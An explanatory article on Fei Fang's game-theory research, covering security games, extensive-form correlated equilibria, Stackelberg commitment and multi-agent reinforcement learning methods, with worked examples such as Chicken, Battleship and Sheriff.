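# Fei Fang's research on equilibrium computation and learning in large multi-agent games

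## Fei Fang's research and the game theory behind it

Fei Fang is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University whose research combines game theory and machine learning. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of strategies that no party has a reason to abandon. People can find an equilibrium of a small game by hand, but much of Fang's work with students and other co-authors deals with games that have too many possible strategies to list. In these games, a program has to approximate an equilibrium or learn to play well through practice.

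According to Aspen Digital's short biography, *Fei Fang*, she is an associate professor in the university's Software and Societal Systems Department and previously earned a doctorate at the University of Southern California and held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard. Her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Fei Fang 0001*, lists four other researchers with the same name, at Alibaba, Stanford and two universities in Beijing.

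### From ferry patrols to general methods

Fang's doctoral adviser was Milind Tambe, a leading figure in the study of security games. Fang's dissertation, *Towards Addressing Spatio-Temporal Aspects in Security Games* (2016), explains that a coast guard cannot protect everything at all times, and that adversaries can watch it and exploit any fixed timetable. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender therefore randomises, committing to a probability distribution over schedules. The attacker learns the distribution, but not which schedule will be used on a given day, and picks the target with the highest expected utility.

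The ferry work, which Fang did with Albert Xin Jiang and Tambe, shows how quickly such a model grows. Patrol boats escort moving ferries, and an attacker can strike at any instant, which gives infinitely many choices. A modeller can limit attacks to a list of set times, but the resulting schedule may leave gaps in protection between them. In one example from the dissertation, the attacker's best expected payoff was 4.99 against a schedule computed with set times and 3.82 against one for continuous time. In a 2022 talk, *Machine Learning and Game Theory for Social Impact*, Fang dated the US Coast Guard's use of the work on the Staten Island Ferry to April 2013. PAWS, a program that plans ranger patrols against poachers, followed in Southeast Asia.

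*Integrating Learning with Game Theory for Societal Challenges* (Fang, 2019) names three obstacles to applying game theory: equilibria of large games are intractable in general, the payoffs are sometimes unknown, and real players are not perfectly rational. For example, poachers do little surveillance before they set their snares. Data can help with unknown payoffs and imperfect players; in 2018, Chun Kai Ling, Fang and J. Zico Kolter showed how to infer a game's payoffs from samples of play. Intractability is a separate problem, and more realistic models make it worse. A ranger on a pre-planned route makes one choice, before leaving the station, but a ranger who follows footprints and a poacher who reacts to the ranger are playing a *sequential game* (or extensive-form game), a tree of moves in which players may not see everything that has happened.

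Fang's publications show roughly when the research expanded beyond patrols. In 2019, Gabriele Farina, Ling, Fang and Tuomas Sandholm published two papers on equilibria with a mediator in sequential games, and neither title mentions patrols. Ling, Kolter and Fang studied large games with a committed leader in 2023. In October of that year, Zelai Xu, Chao Yu, Fang, Yu Wang and Yi Wu posted a study of language models that play the party game Werewolf strategically. The csauthors bibliography *Fei Fang* counts at least 159 papers between 2012 and 2025, including 2025 papers on language models that debate and on training such models by reinforcement learning. Zhicheng Zhang, a doctoral student Fang advises, lists a chess study from February 2026 on the homepage *Zhicheng Zhang*. Fang's work on patrols also continued, with a 2025 paper on anti-poaching patrols by local communities.

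As Fang's research was broadening, IJCAI (2021), which runs one of the main AI conferences, gave her its Computers and Thought Award for outstanding young scientists. The citation praises her integration of machine learning with game theory and mentions security, sustainability and food insecurity, but not the equilibrium algorithms. Aupperlee (2021), in *Fang, Sandholm Honored for Significant Contributions to AI*, reported the prize together with a mid-career award for Sandholm, whose programs play poker at a superhuman level.

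### Equilibria in the game of Chicken

In a *zero-sum game* one side's gain is the other's loss, as in two-player poker. In a *general-sum game* both can gain or both can lose. Chicken is a general-sum game small enough to solve by hand. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can yield or dare. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver yields | Second driver dares |
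|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the given strategies of the others. Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. If the other driver yields, daring gives a payoff of 7 and yielding gives 6. If the other driver dares, yielding gives 2 and daring gives 0.

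A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in which one driver dares and the other yields. Mutual yielding has the highest total payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could raise their payoff from 6 to 7 by daring.

In another Nash equilibrium, both drivers randomise. If the other driver yields with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from yielding and 7*p* from daring. These are equal at *p* = 2/3, so when both drivers yield with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy. Each then has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

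The game can also include a *mediator*, who privately recommends actions to the players but cannot force them to obey. The mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own instruction. The question is whether either driver would have a reason to disobey.

- A driver with the instruction to dare knows that the other has the instruction to yield. Obeying pays 7 and disobeying 6.
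- A driver with the instruction to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or to dare. Obeying pays ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4. Disobeying pays ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5.

Neither driver gains by disobeying, so the mediator's rule is a *correlated equilibrium*, which is a rule for drawing recommendations that every player does best to follow if the others do. Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and the cars never crash.

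The mediator can do slightly better by recommending mutual yielding with probability *q* and splitting the remaining probability evenly between the two outcomes in which one driver dares. A driver told to yield will obey as long as 6*q* + (1 − *q*) is at least 7*q*, so *q* can be at most 1/2. At that limit, each driver expects 5.25. If *q* were any higher, the other driver would be so likely to yield that daring would be the better choice. The recommendations must be private, because a driver who knew that both had been told to yield would dare.

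These conditions are all linear inequalities in the mediator's probabilities, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best correlated equilibrium of a game written as a table like this one. Sequential games are harder because the mediator can give its advice move by move.

A player can also change a game by moving first. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when a leader commits to a strategy and a follower best-responds to it. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has committed to daring. The other driver's best response is to yield, which gives the leader 7 and the follower 2. The leader does better than under anything the mediator offered, and the follower does worse. The leader in Chicken does best by committing to a single action, but a defender with one patrol boat and two equally valuable ferries does better by randomizing,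 because an attacker who knows which ferry has the escort will hit the other one. If the defender escorts each ferry with equal probability, the attacker has an even chance of meeting the boat at either.

When researchers cannot compute an equilibrium exactly, they can measure how far off they are by *regret*, the most a player could have gained by deviating from the strategy or recommendation it followed. In Chicken, for example, a driver who yields in ten rounds while the opponent yields in eight and dares in two collects 8 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 52. Daring throughout would have brought 56, so the regret is 4, or 0.4 a round. Regret can also be measured for each action, as the most a player would have gained by switching to some other action every time it took that one. If the average of this regret over the rounds shrinks to zero for every player, the frequencies of their joint moves approach a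 correlated equilibrium, even without a mediator.

The other measure is *exploitability*, how much best-responding opponents can gain against a strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. Playing each with probability 1/3 reduces exploitability to zero, as does any Nash equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. No opponent can then beat the strategy on average.

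In general-sum games, players who each choose a Nash equilibrium strategy may not reach an equilibrium together. In Chicken, for example, if each driver plays the equilibrium in which the other swerves, neither swerves.

### Why large games are hard

A strategy in a sequential game specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to move. With three actions at each of ten such points, there are 59,049 possible strategies. With twenty points, there are about 3.5 billion. Longer games also have more decision points, because each move opens new branches of the tree. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at more than 6 × 10^161 information states, or situations as one player sees them. Libratus, the program with which Noam Brown and Sandholm beat professional players,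 worked from a simplified version with about 10^12, which grouped similar cards and similar bets, and refined its strategy during play. An opponent can look for whatever such a simplification leaves out, a problem the ferry patrols also ran into.

Hidden information also makes these games harder to solve. A chess player can analyse a position without knowing how it arose. In poker, however, the right bet with a weak hand depends on how often the player would make the same bet with a strong one, because the opponent sees only the bet. A solver therefore cannot split the game tree into parts and solve each one separately without extra care.

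Computing an equilibrium can also be hard. Wang, Yang and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Nash Equilibrium Solver* (2024) that every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, but that computing one in a general-sum game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Standard algorithms such as Lemke–Howson can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the game. Two-player zero-sum games are easier because linear programming solves them in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree itself can be too large for the solver to handle.

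Even if a program finds an equilibrium, it may be the wrong one. The three Nash equilibria of Chicken give the first driver payoffs of 7, 2 and 14/3, and we can't tell from the definition which to expect. Larger general-sum games can have many more equilibria. Learning programs have this problem even when all the players share the same goal. According to Zhang's summary of a 2024 paper by Zhang, Yancheng Liang, Yi Wu and Fang, these programs often miss the equilibria that are best for the group, largely because they explore too little.

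Learning here means *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its world and acts, then receives a reward as the world moves to a new state. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Much of the method's appeal for large games is that nobody has to list the strategies first. If the game needs an opponent, *self-play* trains the agent against current or past copies of itself.

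The standard theory assumes a stable environment. As Yang and Wang explain, a single learner has a fixed best policy as long as the rules that produce the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time. Other learners break that condition, because a move that earned a high reward may earn a low one once they have adapted to it. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*, and it occurs even in rock-paper-scissors. One agent plays rock, so the other learns to play paper. The first then switches to scissors, the second to rock, and so on. After six such switches both are back where they started, even though every switch was a best response to the opponent's current move.

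## Computing equilibria when players follow advice or a leader commits

Players with a mediator or a committed leader have a fixed rule to respond to, unlike the agents in the rock-paper-scissors chase. Finding a good rule is hard in a large sequential game because it has to cover every position the players might reach, including those that only come up after someone disobeys.

### Advice that arrives move by move

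In an ordinary correlated equilibrium of a sequential game, the mediator draws a complete plan for each player and gives it to that player before the first move. In an *extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (EFCE), which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced in 2008, the mediator draws the plans in the same way, but players see each recommended move only when they reach the decision point where it applies. A player who disobeys receives no further recommendations.

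The mediator's rule is an EFCE if, when the other players obey, no player can get a higher expected payoff than by always obeying if they instead obey until they receive a particular recommendation, then ignore it and all later advice and play a strategy of their own until the game ends. This must hold for every recommendation the mediator might make at any decision point and every strategy the player might switch to.

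Players in an EFCE know less when they decide whether to obey than players in an ordinary correlated equilibrium, so the mediator can get them to follow a wider range of advice. Every ordinary correlated equilibrium is also an EFCE, but the reverse is not true. Von Stengel and Forges also showed that a fairly small set of linear constraints describes all the EFCEs of a two-player game, provided that players never forget what they have seen or done (*perfect recall*) and that the game has no chance moves, such as dice rolls or card deals. The second condition excludes poker. With chance moves or a third player, finding the EFCE with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. A polynomial-time algorithm can still find an EFCE, but it is too slow for anything beyond tiny games.

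### A mediator against a deviator

Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, turned the search for an EFCE into a two-player zero-sum game. A mediator chooses a recommendation plan ξ, which is a list of probabilities for combinations of the players' moves. An imaginary deviator chooses which recommendations to disobey and what to play afterwards, written *y*. The deviator's gain has the form ξᵀ*Ay*, where the matrix *A* holds the game's payoffs, and the mediator looks for the plan that makes the largest possible gain as small as possible:

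min over ξ, max over *y*, of ξᵀ*Ay*.

Every game of this kind has an EFCE, so the answer is always zero, and a plan that achieves zero leaves players no profitable way to disobey. The mediator can also require a minimum total payoff for the players. This formulation lets researchers use existing fast methods for zero-sum games. Even a simple method, which repeatedly adjusts the plan against the best current deviation, took 52 seconds on a problem with 3.89 million plan entries, while Gurobi, a commercial linear-programming solver, took almost three and a half minutes to reach the same accuracy.

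The paper also introduced two test games. In one, Battleship, each player hides a ship and the two take turns firing. In the version the authors analyse most closely, each side has three squares, a one-square ship and two shots. A player gains 1 point for sinking the opponent's ship and loses 2 if their own is sunk. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, both players hide and fire at random, and both ships survive only one time in nine.

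With the best EFCE, both ships survive with probability 5/18, which is two and a half times as often. The mediator assigns each ship a random square and then mostly tells the players to miss on purpose. If the first player obeys, the opening shot hits with probability only 2/27. The first player therefore knows that the opponent's ship is almost certainly on one of the other two squares, but firing at one of them is risky because, if the shot misses, the mediator tells the opponent where the first player's ship is. Disobeying wins 1 point slightly less than half the time and otherwise loses 2, for an average of about −0.6, compared with −1/9 for obeying.

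The first player also averages −1/9 in the Nash equilibrium, so only the second player benefits from mediation, with an average that rises from −7/9 to −11/18. As the penalty for losing a ship grows, the probability that the mediator can keep both ships afloat rises toward 1/3, and the advantage of moving first disappears.

In the other game, Sheriff, a Smuggler secretly loads illegal items and offers the Sheriff a bribe of 0, 1 or 2. The Smuggler gains 5 for each item that gets through and pays a fine of 1 for each item the Sheriff finds. An inspection that finds nothing costs the Sheriff 1. The two can bargain for several rounds, but only the last bribe counts.

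With room for three items and one round of bargaining, the best EFCE gives the Smuggler 3.89 and the Sheriff 1.43. A second round raises these payoffs to 8 and 2. The first bribe doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, but the mediator uses it as a passcode. The mediator tells the Smuggler to load either one item or three, and reveals the passcode only after the Smuggler has complied. If the first bribe is wrong, the Sheriff inspects the cargo. A Smuggler who loads three items after being told to load one has a one-in-three chance of guessing the code, so the expected payoff is ⅓ × 13 − ⅔ × 3, or about 2.33, compared with 3 for obeying. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, the Smuggler would see the code before loading, so it would not deter the Smuggler from disobeying.

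Both games depend heavily on a trusted mediator. In Battleship, the mediator knows where the ships are and may reveal a location only as a punishment. In Sheriff, someone has to stop a Smuggler with three items from opening the envelope meant for a Smuggler with one. Farina and colleagues point out that cryptography can replace physical envelopes, but the system would still need a way to check what the Smuggler had loaded.

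### Building valid plans step by step

On a Battleship problem with 111 million plan entries, Gurobi ran out of memory and the simple method needed about an hour for each step. Most of that hour went into keeping the plan consistent. A plan is a table with a row for each sequence of moves by one player and a column for each sequence by the other. If the mediator recommends an opening move with probability 0.6, the entries in that move's row for the second player's options at any one decision point must add up to 0.6. The same rule applies to the columns, so correcting one total can make another wrong.

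The same four researchers solved this problem in a second paper that year, *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019). Their algorithm fills in the table in an order that never requires corrections. Suppose the first player chooses between two moves and the second player has two separate decision points. The algorithm divides the total probability of 1 between the first player's moves, for example into 0.6 and 0.4. It then divides each of these among the second player's options, separately for each decision point, and adds the results to get the column totals. If it instead started with the column totals and divided them independently, the first player's opening move could get inconsistent probabilities, such as 0.6 at one decision point and 0.5 at the other.

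The authors proved that a suitable order exists for every two-player game with perfect recall and no chance moves. They call each step a *scaled extension*. If *X* is the set of tables filled in so far and *Y* is the set of ways to divide a probability of 1, the step produces

{(*x*, *y*) : *x* ∈ *X*, *y* ∈ *h*(*x*)*Y*},

where *h*(*x*) is the amount to divide. To add entries up instead, the algorithm uses the same operation with *Y* = {1}. A small learning rule at each division keeps its own regret low, and together these rules keep the mediator's regret low. The mediator and the deviator then play each other repeatedly, and their average strategies approach a solution. Each round takes time proportional to the number of table entries.

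Farina and colleagues compared the new algorithm with Gurobi on three Battleship problems, using a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The new algorithm ran on all three. Gurobi could solve only the smallest, although it converged faster there once it had finished its setup. On the largest problem, which had 111 million entries, the new algorithm took 40 seconds to work out the order of steps and used at most 2 gigabytes of memory, while Gurobi would have needed more than 500.

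### Refining a plan during play

Even with this algorithm, the mediator must compute the whole table in advance, although the players will follow only one path through the game. Libratus avoided this by refining its rough strategy, or *blueprint*, only for the part of the game that play reached. Ling and Fang (2022), in *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, adapted this idea to a mediator, again for two-player games without chance moves.

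The mediator gives advice from the blueprint until the players enter a *subgame*, a part of the tree that they cannot leave and both know they have entered. In Battleship, the shots fired so far can define the subgame, because both players have seen them. The mediator then computes a better plan for that subgame alone. Ling and Fang showed that the table entries for different subgames do not overlap, so the mediator can refine the plan for one subgame without contradicting the plan for another.

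The danger is that a change late in the game can create a reason to disobey earlier. A refinement that raises the players' total payoff might also reward someone who disobeyed before the subgame began. Players who know the mediator's method can foresee this, and since they don't know which subgame they will reach, they have to consider how the mediator would refine all of them. Ling and Fang therefore call a refinement *safe* only if it passes a test for every recommendation in the game. The most that a player can gain by disobeying must be either zero or less, or no more than under the blueprint. To guarantee this, the mediator follows three rules:

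- Disobeying a recommendation inside the subgame must not become more profitable than it was under the blueprint.
- A player who has obeyed so far must receive at least a certain payoff from the subgame.
- A player who has already disobeyed must receive at most a certain payoff from it.

The minimum and maximum payoffs come from the blueprint. Suppose obeying an early recommendation is worth 10 under the blueprint and disobeying is worth 6. Because of this difference of 4, the refinements may lower the value of obeying to 8 and raise the value of disobeying to 8. The algorithm divides these allowed changes among the subgames that could follow. If disobeying was already profitable, the refinements may neither lower the value of obeying nor raise the value of disobeying. The blueprint satisfies all these limits, so a solution always exists.

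Ling and Fang tested refinement on Battleship, using blueprints in which the players moved more or less at random. Refinement made no difference in the smallest game. In the largest, with six squares, three shots each and a loss penalty of 5, it halved the players' combined expected loss in the subgame they examined. Each refinement took at most 10 seconds. A second version, based on regret minimisation, handled games whose full plans would not fit in memory. The safety guarantee is only relative to the blueprint, so if the blueprint gave players strong reasons to disobey, a safe refinement may leave those reasons in place.

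### What a leader can promise

A leader who commits to a strategy can also influence others through promises and threats. In one example, the follower moves first and can stop or continue. Stopping gives the leader 1 and the follower 2. If the follower continues, the leader chooses between A, which gives the leader 5 and the follower 1, and B, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 3. Without commitment, the leader would choose A. The follower foresees this and stops, so the leader gets only 1.

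*Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (Ling, Kolter and Fang, 2022) studies games like this one, in which both players see every move. In a zero-sum game, a program can summarise a position by a single number, its value, but here it needs a curve, the *enforceable payoff frontier*, which shows the highest payoff *U*(μ) that the leader can get while giving the follower a payoff of μ.

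The program computes these curves from the end of the game backwards. At the leader's choice between A and B, mixing the two can give the follower anything from 1 to 3, and the frontier is the straight line

*U*(μ) = 5 − 2.5(μ − 1).

At the follower's choice, the program removes promises too small to persuade the follower to continue. The follower can get 2 by stopping, so only the part of the line with μ of at least 2 remains, from (2, 2.5) to (3, 0), with the follower's payoff written first. Stopping adds the point (2, 1), but this lies below the line and doesn't help the leader. The leader's best remaining point is (2, 2.5). To keep this promise, the leader commits to choosing A and B with equal probability, which gives the follower ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 and the leader ½ × 5 = 2.5. The follower is then indifferent between stopping and continuing, and by convention chooses what is better for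 the leader, which is to continue. Promising 2.01 would break the tie and reduce the leader's payoff by only 0.025.

At a follower's position, the general backup rule takes the curve for each possible next position and removes any promised payoff smaller than what the follower could get by moving elsewhere and facing the leader's harshest response. It then joins the remaining curves and takes their upper concave envelope, the highest curve that mixing between them can reach. At a leader's position, it skips the removal step. Because the rule lets the leader recommend moves to the follower and punish disobedience, the solution is a Stackelberg version of the EFCE.

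The commitment may not be credible, because the leader can sometimes gain by breaking it. In the example, if the leader's coin toss selects B, the leader would get 5 instead of 0 by switching to A. Ling and colleagues justify commitment by repeated play, since a leader who breaks a promise will face a less cooperative follower next time. This argument is weaker if the players meet only once, or if the follower cannot tell whether the leader tossed a fair coin.

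Large games have too many positions to compute a frontier for each one, so Ling and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the frontiers. The network represents each frontier as a few points joined by straight lines. Training moves its estimate for a position closer to the frontier that the backup rule computes from its estimates for the next positions.

Small errors can cause the leader large losses. In one of the paper's examples, the leader expects a payoff of 4.5 from a plan that promises the follower 1, but the follower can get only slightly less than 1. The follower sees that the leader cannot keep the promise and leaves, and the leader gets −10. To prevent this, the authors restrict the network to payoffs that the follower can actually receive, so the follower always has a reason to follow the recommendations, however poorly the network is trained.

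If the estimate at every position is within ε of what the backup rule gives, the leader's payoff is within 2*D*ε of the best possible, where *D* is the length of the longest game. The estimated curves can drift by up to ε with each move, and playing according to them can lower the leader's payoff by the same amount again. The authors admit that training very rarely achieves a small error at every position, so this guarantee will seldom apply in full.

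The method still did well in tests. In one game, Tantrum, the follower repeatedly chooses whether to give in. Each time it does, the leader gains 1 and the follower loses more than 1. If the follower refuses, the leader can throw a tantrum, which makes both players lose 1. Without commitment, the threat is not credible and the leader gets nothing. Over 25 rounds, a leader who commits to tantrums can threaten the follower with a total loss of 25, so if the follower loses 5.1 each time it gives in, the leader can extract about 4.9 concessions on average. The network came close to the optimum in this game, which has more than a trillion positions. In a version where the stakes changed from round to round, its results got worse as the game got longer but stayed well ahead of a simple greedy strategy.

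The method assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs, which determine the promises and threats. It also needs the follower's payoff at each position under the leader's harshest play and under its most generous play. Approximating these two payoffs preserves the follower's incentives but removes the guarantee that the leader's payoff is close to the best possible.

### Later results on correlated equilibria

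Later work relaxed several of these restrictions. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) showed that players can reach an EFCE without a central solver if each uses a suitable learning rule based only on their own payoffs, although no one can choose which EFCE they reach.

*Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends the contest between mediator and deviator to finding the best equilibrium in games with any number of players. On 23 test problems, its algorithm was typically more than ten times as fast as linear programming. Finding the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) is still NP-hard in general.

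Results from 2026 also make the move-by-move version look like a good choice. An EFCE can always be found in polynomial time, but for decades nobody knew how hard it was to find an ordinary correlated equilibrium of a sequential game. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, proved that it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, working out the proof interactively with an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also proved that it is just as hard, even with two players, if the mediator may mix only a limited number of joint plans. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) had already shown similar hardness for a broader class of games.

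In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by replacing its recommended plan, whatever rule it uses to choose the replacement. An EFCE guarantees this for only some rules. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) gives efficient algorithms for equilibria between these two, which cover much larger families of rules than an EFCE does, as long as a manageable number of parameters can describe them.

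*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) also relaxes the assumption of known payoffs. The mediator knows the rules of the game but not the players' payoffs. It offers payments, observes how each game ends and gradually steers the players toward the EFCE it prefers. The guaranteed rate is slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, playing 10,000 times as many games reduces the bound on the mediator's shortfall by a factor of 10 and the bound on the average payment by a factor of only about 3.

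## Learning equilibrium strategies with reinforcement learning

Most methods for mediators and leaders need to know the game's payoffs in advance. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't, as long as it has a simulator to practise in. However, agents that each pursue their own reward may never reach an equilibrium, as in the rock-paper-scissors chase. Some learning methods can't represent that game's equilibrium, because they pick one action in each situation, and an opponent who knows that action wins every round. *Policy gradient* methods can randomise, because they learn a probability for each action and shift it in the direction that raises expected reward. But Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that in plain self-play these methods generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

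In general-sum games, agents can also settle on an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. For example, two hunters who could catch a stag together may each learn to catch hares alone, because early in training the other hunter too rarely joins the stag hunt. Fang and Yi Wu, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, studied these and related problems with students and other colleagues in five papers between 2018 and 2023.

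### Adding one best response at a time

The *double oracle* method stops the chase by keeping old strategies. It starts with a few strategies for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Play the known strategies against each other, put the results in a payoff table and compute a Nash equilibrium of this small game.
2. Search the full game for each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy.
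3. Add the best responses to the table, or stop if neither player has a new one.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, the first round adds paper. Both then play paper, so the second round adds scissors. The table's equilibrium is now to play each move a third of the time, which no other strategy can beat. With exact best responses, the method always reaches a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game.

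Exact best responses take too long to find in large games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) trains neural networks to approximate them in a game between a ranger and a poacher. The poacher enters a grid at a random point and sets snares, while the ranger tries to remove the snares and catch the poacher. Both leave footprints, but each sees the other's footprints only in their own current cell. The networks, called *deep Q-networks*, estimate the total future reward of each action so that the agent can choose the one with the highest estimate.

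Other researchers had already put reinforcement learning into the double oracle loop, a combination known as *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). Each best response takes so long to train that PSRO gets through only a few rounds in a large game. The new algorithm, DeDOL, tries to make each round count:

- It starts from sensible strategies instead of random networks. The first ranger strategy is to walk to the edge of the area and along it until footprints appear, then follow them.
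- During training, the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy 85% of the time and otherwise picks any of its known strategies at random. This keeps the response from becoming too specialised.
- It first trains on separate games in which the poacher has only one entry point, then combines the resulting strategies in a table for the full game.

On a 3×3 grid with four time steps, the researchers could calculate the poacher's exact best response. After a day of computing, DeDOL's ranger scored 0.85 against it on a map with randomly spread animals, compared with 0.65 for plain PSRO and −0.04 for the footprint-following strategy. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a standard method for poker, scored higher, at 1.01. CFR tracks the regret for every action at every decision point and plays the actions with positive regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy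 approaches a Nash equilibrium.

CFR was infeasible on a 5×5 grid, which has more than 10^20 information states. On a 7×7 grid, DeDOL scored −0.54, footprint-following −4.06 and plain PSRO −10.65. Each ranger was scored against a poacher trained to beat it, so a better poacher could lower the scores. The convergence proof doesn't cover DeDOL's results, because the best responses were approximate and the algorithm completed only four rounds in five days. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information*, Sharma, Dickerson and Tokekar (2022) later reported better results than the existing method, using a simpler training procedure.

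### Training backward from the last round

A Nash equilibrium requires sensible play only in situations that the players' strategies can lead to. In other situations, a strategy may include foolish moves or threats that nobody would carry out, which becomes a problem if a player's mistake leads there. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* requires every player's strategy to be a best response from every point onward, given the player's beliefs about what they cannot see. Players update these beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever it applies.

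Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games*, studied games with a fixed number of rounds in which one player has a private type. In their Tagging game, the first player is either an ally or an enemy, and the second player gains 10 for tagging an enemy but loses 20 for tagging an ally. If *b*(λ) is the second player's belief that the first is of type λ, and π(*a* | λ) is the probability that this type chooses action *a*, then after seeing *a* the belief becomes

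*b*′(λ) = *b*(λ) π(*a* | λ) / Σ *b*(λ′) π(*a* | λ′),

where the sum runs over all the types.

At one starting position, the trained enemy moved up 93% of the time and the trained ally 84%. After seeing that move, a second player who had thought the two types equally likely would raise the probability of an enemy to only about 53% (0.93/(0.93 + 0.84)). An agent trained by a simpler method always moved up as an enemy and left as an ally, so its first move revealed its type.

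Ordinary self-play always starts at the beginning of the game and learns little about positions it rarely reaches. *Temporal-induced self-play* (TISP) instead trains the last round first. For each of several sampled beliefs, it places the agents in random states and trains a policy for that round. The results give the value of reaching the last round, so the round before it can also be trained as a one-round game, and so on back to the start. During play, the program blends the policies trained for nearby beliefs, giving closer ones more weight. Using beliefs avoids storing a separate policy for each history, which would be impractical in long games because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

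For zero-sum games with finitely many states, Chen and colleagues proved that no player can gain more than

ε = *L*(*dU* + *c*/√*T*)

by changing strategy at any point. Here *L* is the number of rounds, *d* is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest sampled one, *U* is *L* times the range of payoffs in a round, *T* is the number of training iterations and *c* is a constant. With more samples and longer training, ε shrinks toward zero. The catch is that covering all possible beliefs gets much more expensive as the number of types grows.

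In a ten-round security game with two targets and two attacker types, TISP's average ε was 0.88, compared with 15.18 for a network that learned from the full history by ordinary self-play. TISP did about as well in general-sum versions, where the proof doesn't apply. A mathematical programming method was far more accurate in games of up to six rounds but ran out of memory at eight.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium can still give a player a low payoff. In another test game, the first player did best by revealing its type, because it earned 5 if the second player then risked a guess. The policy gradient version of TISP learned this strategy, and the first player earned between 5.3 and 6, depending on its type. A regret-based version ended close to another perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the second player never guessed and the first earned only 1.

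### Practising on easier games

TISP works through the rounds in a fixed order. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, instead choose where practice starts based on the agents' progress. They illustrate the benefit with a game of up to *n* rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The first player earns 1 for winning every round, and the game ends with no reward as soon as that player fails to win. With ten rounds and random play, only one game in 59,049 produces a reward. If an agent always starts at the first round, the number of samples it needs therefore grows like 3ⁿ. If it first learns the last round, then the last two and so on, the number grows only in proportion to *n*.

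In most games, nobody knows the best order. Ideally, the agents would practise most in states where their estimated value is furthest from the equilibrium value, but the equilibrium is what they are trying to find. The algorithm, SACL, stores states that the agents have visited and gives each state *s* the weight

*w*(*s*) = α × (average change in estimated value)² + (variance of the two players' estimates).

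The first term is large if the estimates have changed a lot since the previous checkpoint. The second is large if the players' estimates of the state's value differ after the sign of one is flipped, which is needed because the game is zero-sum. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. SACL starts 70% of practice games from stored states and the rest from the normal start. It chooses stored states with high weights more often. When storage is full, it keeps states that are far apart.

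Fang and her coauthors tested SACL with MAPPO, a multi-agent policy gradient method. In their hide-and-seek game, two hiders and a seeker can move and lock a box and a ramp. Agents typically go through four stages: the hiders run and the seeker chases, the hiders build a fort with the box, the seeker uses the ramp to get in, and the hiders learn to defend against the ramp. SACL reached all four stages with half as many samples as MAPPO with ordinary self-play. It also had the lowest approximate exploitability in three football exercises. In the exercise with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.83 for self-play and 0.85 for PSRO. The gap was small in the other two, and each result averages only three training runs.

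SACL keeps any convergence guarantee of the learning method it uses, as long as it continues to train from the normal starting state. MAPPO has no such guarantee, so the evidence for SACL with MAPPO comes from experiments. SACL also needs a simulator that can restart from any stored state.

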